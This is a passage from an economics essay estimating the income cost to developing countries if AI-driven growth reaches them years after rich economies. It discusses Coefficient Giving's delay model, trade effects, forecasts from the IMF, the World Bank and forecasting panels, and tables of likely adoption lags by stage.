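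With a ten-year delay, average income in the developing world after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Both paths have completed the takeoff by then, but the delayed one has had ten years of ordinary growth in place of ten years at 18%. If ordinary growth is 2%, growing 16 percentage points faster for ten years multiplies income by about five.

The estimated income loss for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China is $1.2 quadrillion in today's money, about eleven times what the world now produces in a year. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion. Coefficient Giving, which uses such estimates to choose between grants, equates that with saving 115 million lives. This figure is a conversion from income, not a forecast of deaths. The method assigns the same value to a 1% rise in one person's income for one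 year, whether the person is rich or poor, and compares the total with the value placed on saving a life.

The loss is measured against an unlikely future in which poor countries automate as early as rich ones. Even with the delay, average income in these countries would rise from $4,200 to about $23,000 in 25 years if growth climbs steadily from 2% to 18% during the takeoff. By then, it would reach about $7,000 without AI and about $114,000 with AI and no delay.

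If growth stays at 18% everywhere, the gap lasts, and incomes in the follower countries remain a fifth of what they could have been. If the boost is temporary, the leaders slow down first and the followers catch up, but only after years of lower income.

### Why the delay may not stay at ten years

The formula suggests that D would not stay constant. If wages follow incomes, a fivefold widening of the income gap makes labour in poor countries five times cheaper relative to labour in rich ones, which raises R from 10 to 50. With costs still halving every three years, the wait grows from 10 years to 17. The delay could therefore grow longer by widening the income gap. But wages in rich countries may not keep up with incomes if machines do most of the work.

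Costs could also fall faster. If AI helps design and build robots so well that their cost halves every year, a fiftyfold disadvantage would take less than six years to overcome. The wait could be shorter for software. If the cost of an AI agent halves every six months, a tenfold disadvantage would take 20 months to overcome. The same country could therefore be two years behind in translation and 15 years behind in construction.

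The formula works less well for obstacles that money can't easily remove. The district health office that needs fifteen months of approvals for a new records system will still need them no matter how cheap the system becomes. Coefficient Giving counts missing electricity, data and managers as part of the cost of machines. That is reasonable for electricity, because an employer can buy a generator, but not for legal permission, such as a nurse's right to order a blood test, which can't be bought.

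Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many countries never completed earlier technological revolutions. Their curves levelled off at a lower point, as Comin and Mestieri found for intensity of use. Coefficient Giving agrees that assuming a complete but delayed takeoff is probably too optimistic, and points out that a lower endpoint would strengthen its main argument. A lower endpoint would also change the recommendations, because cutting a year from D does little for a country that stops halfway.

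The most hopeful objection is that AI itself will shorten the delay, for instance by giving a chemical plant in Nigeria the engineering knowledge it lacks. Coefficient Giving considers this a real reason for hope, but too weak to overcome high machine costs and low wages. Its answer is convincing for robots, because I-beams and diggers matter more there than advice. It is much less convincing for offices, schools and clinics, where more of the work is with information.

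### Physical work, migration and transfers

The central case depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point becomes much less important without such robots. Growth in the leading economies would taper off earlier, because people would still have to do the tasks that robots couldn't. Poor countries have many young workers and could specialise in physical work whose products they can export. If AI designed a thousand new products but people still had to sew and assemble them, demand for those workers might rise.

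The model also leaves out migration and transfers. Suppose 5 of every 100 people work abroad, where incomes are five times higher, and send home a fifth of what they earn. Each sends home the equivalent of one local income, so the 95 who stay gain about 5%. If incomes abroad become 25 times higher, the same five people send enough to raise incomes at home by 26%. Migration therefore helps more as the income gap widens, provided rich countries still want the workers, which they may not if robots can do almost everything.

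The essay's figures imply that developing countries outside China now produce about $23 trillion a year and the rest of the world about $87 trillion. If the rest of the world transferred 1% of its income to these countries, their income would rise by almost 4%. After a fivefold widening of the gap, the same 1% would add 19%, and making up the whole shortfall would take about a fifth of the rest of the world's income. Donor countries give well under 1% today. Transfers would also let people buy more without making clinics or factories more productive, so recipients would depend on donors continuing to pay.

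### Cheaper imports and weaker exports

A country can gain from AI it doesn't use, by importing goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. But it may also earn less from its exports if foreign producers can now make the same things more cheaply. Suppose a country spends $100 on foreign software and earns $100 from answering phones for foreign companies. If AI lowers both prices by 10%, the country saves $10 on software and earns $10 less from answering phones.

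In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated the balance for members of the G20 and of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They first calculated how much AI would raise productivity in each industry over ten years by multiplying the gain on a typical task, the share of tasks AI can help with, and the rise in the share of firms using AI. For example, a 30% gain on 40% of tasks in an extra 25% of firms would raise productivity by 3%. They then put these gains into a model of trade between 76 economies.

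In their central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD countries. The United States and countries with large financial and professional services sectors are near the top of that range, while Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. The range falls to 0.03 to 0.4 points if AI spreads only as fast as electricity did, and rises to 0.2 to 1.2 points if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

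Cheaper imports provide up to half the gains in some Latin American and central European countries. To find out whether a country could rely on them alone, Filippucci and colleagues reran the model for each country, assuming that it adopted no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year, because lost export earnings and tougher competition at home cancelled almost all the benefit of lower import prices. Countries that sell finance or IT services lost the most, as did sellers of oil and metals, whose customers can easily switch to another supplier.

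Slow adoption also explains more of the differences between countries than their mix of industries does. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, labour productivity would grow by an extra 0.7 percentage points a year even in the countries that gain least, instead of about 0.1. But the adoption figures for Latin America are all statistical predictions, because no comparable surveys exist there.

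No low-income country appears in the published results. A country that exports coffee and imports medicines might do better from trade than Mexico, because AI will probably lower the cost of designing drugs sooner than the cost of picking coffee. Coefficient Giving expects demand to grow mainly for minerals, energy and tourism, and sees no reason for Ethiopia's garment factories to become more competitive once robots can sew. Growth in mineral exports can raise a country's income without changing the jobs most of its people do.

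### What other forecasters expect

The International Monetary Fund's estimates for Sub-Saharan Africa are far smaller. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI would raise the region's output by 0.4% in total over ten years under current conditions. About four-fifths of jobs there have little overlap with what current AI can do, and few people use it. In a high-adoption scenario, the gain is 4.0%, or nearly half a percentage point a year.

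The tenfold difference comes mostly from assumptions about how AI is used. Under present conditions, productivity rises by 0.2%. Extending AI to more kinds of work adds 0.3 percentage points, faster adoption adds 0.8, and larger gains in farming add another 0.8, for a total of 2.1%. Investment accounts for the rest of the rise in output. For farming, Schindler and colleagues cite a study in which farmers who received AI advice by text message harvested 16.6% more than similar farmers who did not. The study compared matched groups over one season, so the larger harvests may reflect the motivation of the farmers who signed up rather than the advice. The high scenario also requires better electricity, connections and skills, and it is not a forecast that governments will provide them.

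Using a global model, IMF economists also found that rich countries would probably still gain more from AI than low-income countries, even if low-income countries became better prepared and had better access to data and technology (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Impact of AI*).

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) considers three cases in which AI adds 0.6, 1 or about 1.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2039. It assumes the same gains in rich and developing economies, and therefore no lag, so it describes the results as upper bounds.

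Panels of forecasters expect more growth than the IMF does, though much less than 18%. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how fast economies would grow in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports median answers of 5% a year for advanced economies, which have recently grown at about 2%, and close to 6% for developing ones, which grew at 4.4% in 2025. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies and at least 11% in developing ones.

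Poorer economies would therefore still grow faster than rich ones, but catching up would take longer. If poorer economies grow by 4.4% a year and rich ones by 2%, the ratio of rich to poor countries' total output halves in about 30 years. If the rates are 6% and 5%, halving takes 73 years. Populations also grow faster in developing countries, so income per person might not converge at all. Some forecasters feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poorer ones of the usual route out of poverty.

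The same panel forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 500,000 deaths in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. A year's delay in bringing the benefits to patients could therefore cause up to about a million more deaths. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these diseases going.

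Economists forecast slower growth than AI experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. They expected the American economy to be growing at 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, and at 2.5% overall. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

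The date of any takeoff is also uncertain. Even if AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, employers might take years longer to hand over all the work to it. A later takeoff would give poor countries more time to build power lines and train staff before the leading countries speed up. But knowing the date would not help much in estimating how far behind poor countries would be at that point.

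### How much depends on growth and how much on the lag

Coefficient Giving's model can separate the two disagreements. The table shows the income of a country that follows the leaders' path after a delay, as a share of its income without the delay. It assumes that ordinary growth is 2% and that both paths have completed the takeoff.

| Growth after the takeoff | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
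|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 94% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 85% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 18% | 73% | 45% | 20% | 4% |

The top row is close to Filippucci and colleagues' estimate for the countries that gain most, and the second row matches the Forecasting Research Institute's median for rich countries under rapid progress. With a ten-year delay, the loss is 10% of income in the top row and 80% in the bottom row. At 3% growth, doubling the delay to twenty years raises the loss only from 10% to 18%.

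Most of the disagreement about the cost is therefore about growth in the leading economies. The loss depends on the extra growth multiplied by the delay. Forecasts of extra growth range from about 1 to 16 percentage points, and plausible delays from about 2 to 20 years. For people who expect 18% growth, the delay may be the most important number in development economics, while those who expect little from AI have less reason to worry about it.

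The order is reversed for a single poor country deciding what to do. Its government has little influence over growth in America, but the IMF's tenfold range for Sub-Saharan Africa comes largely from things African governments can influence.

The table leaves out countries that never complete the takeoff. In Imam and Temple's scenarios and in the Nelson–Phelps model, a country can stay behind indefinitely, and its loss then isn't limited to a number of years.

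### Likely delays by stage

The ranges below are judgements, not model outputs. They show how many years a country would lag behind the leading economies in reaching each milestone, and are meant to cover roughly two countries in three.

| Stage and milestone | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries | What would change the range most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: most adults can reach a capable AI system | 0–5 years | 5–15 years | Cost of phones and data, electricity |
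| Routine use: a third of working-age adults use AI every week | 2–7 years | 6–15 years | Local languages, voice services, free versions |
| Intensive use: most large employers and public agencies rely on AI in their main work | 5–15 years | 10–25 years, or never | Ability of agents to adapt systems, authority to reorganise |
| Productivity: AI has raised national productivity by as large a percentage as it did in the leading economies | 8–20 years | 15–40 years, or never | Management, finance, robots, growth at the frontier |

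Access is the easiest to judge. A person with a working connection can use AI almost as soon as an American can, so the delay is mainly the time it takes to connect people who don't have one, including some 900 million in Sub-Saharan Africa. Satellite connections and cheaper phones could bring the range for low-income countries down to about five years, but expensive data could keep many people out much longer.

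Microsoft's figures allow a rough first estimate of the lag in routine use. The share of people in the Global South who use AI rose by about 3 percentage points in the year to mid-2026, to 16.2%. At that pace, the South would take a little over two more years to reach the North's level of early 2025, which puts it slightly more than three years behind. Weekly use will take longer to spread than the occasional use that Microsoft counts. The average also obscures the situation in low-income countries, where far fewer people are online.

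The range for intensive use is wider because the evidence is mixed. Use of computers and the internet levelled off in developing economies at half the level of advanced economies or less, which is why the table includes "never". But neither technology could install itself, as AI agents might. If agents can connect a ministry's databases, train its staff and keep the system running, five to ten years would be a reasonable estimate even for many low-income countries. Intensive use may take more than twenty-five years if every project still needs a foreign contractor and a new law.

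Productivity comes last because it depends on the other stages and on reorganising work. The lower end of each range assumes that most gains come from software, that governments fix the worst shortages of power and skills, and that growth in the leading economies doesn't speed up much. If the gains come mainly from robots, low wages will delay them. If growth at the frontier reaches 10% or more, the milestone will keep rising.
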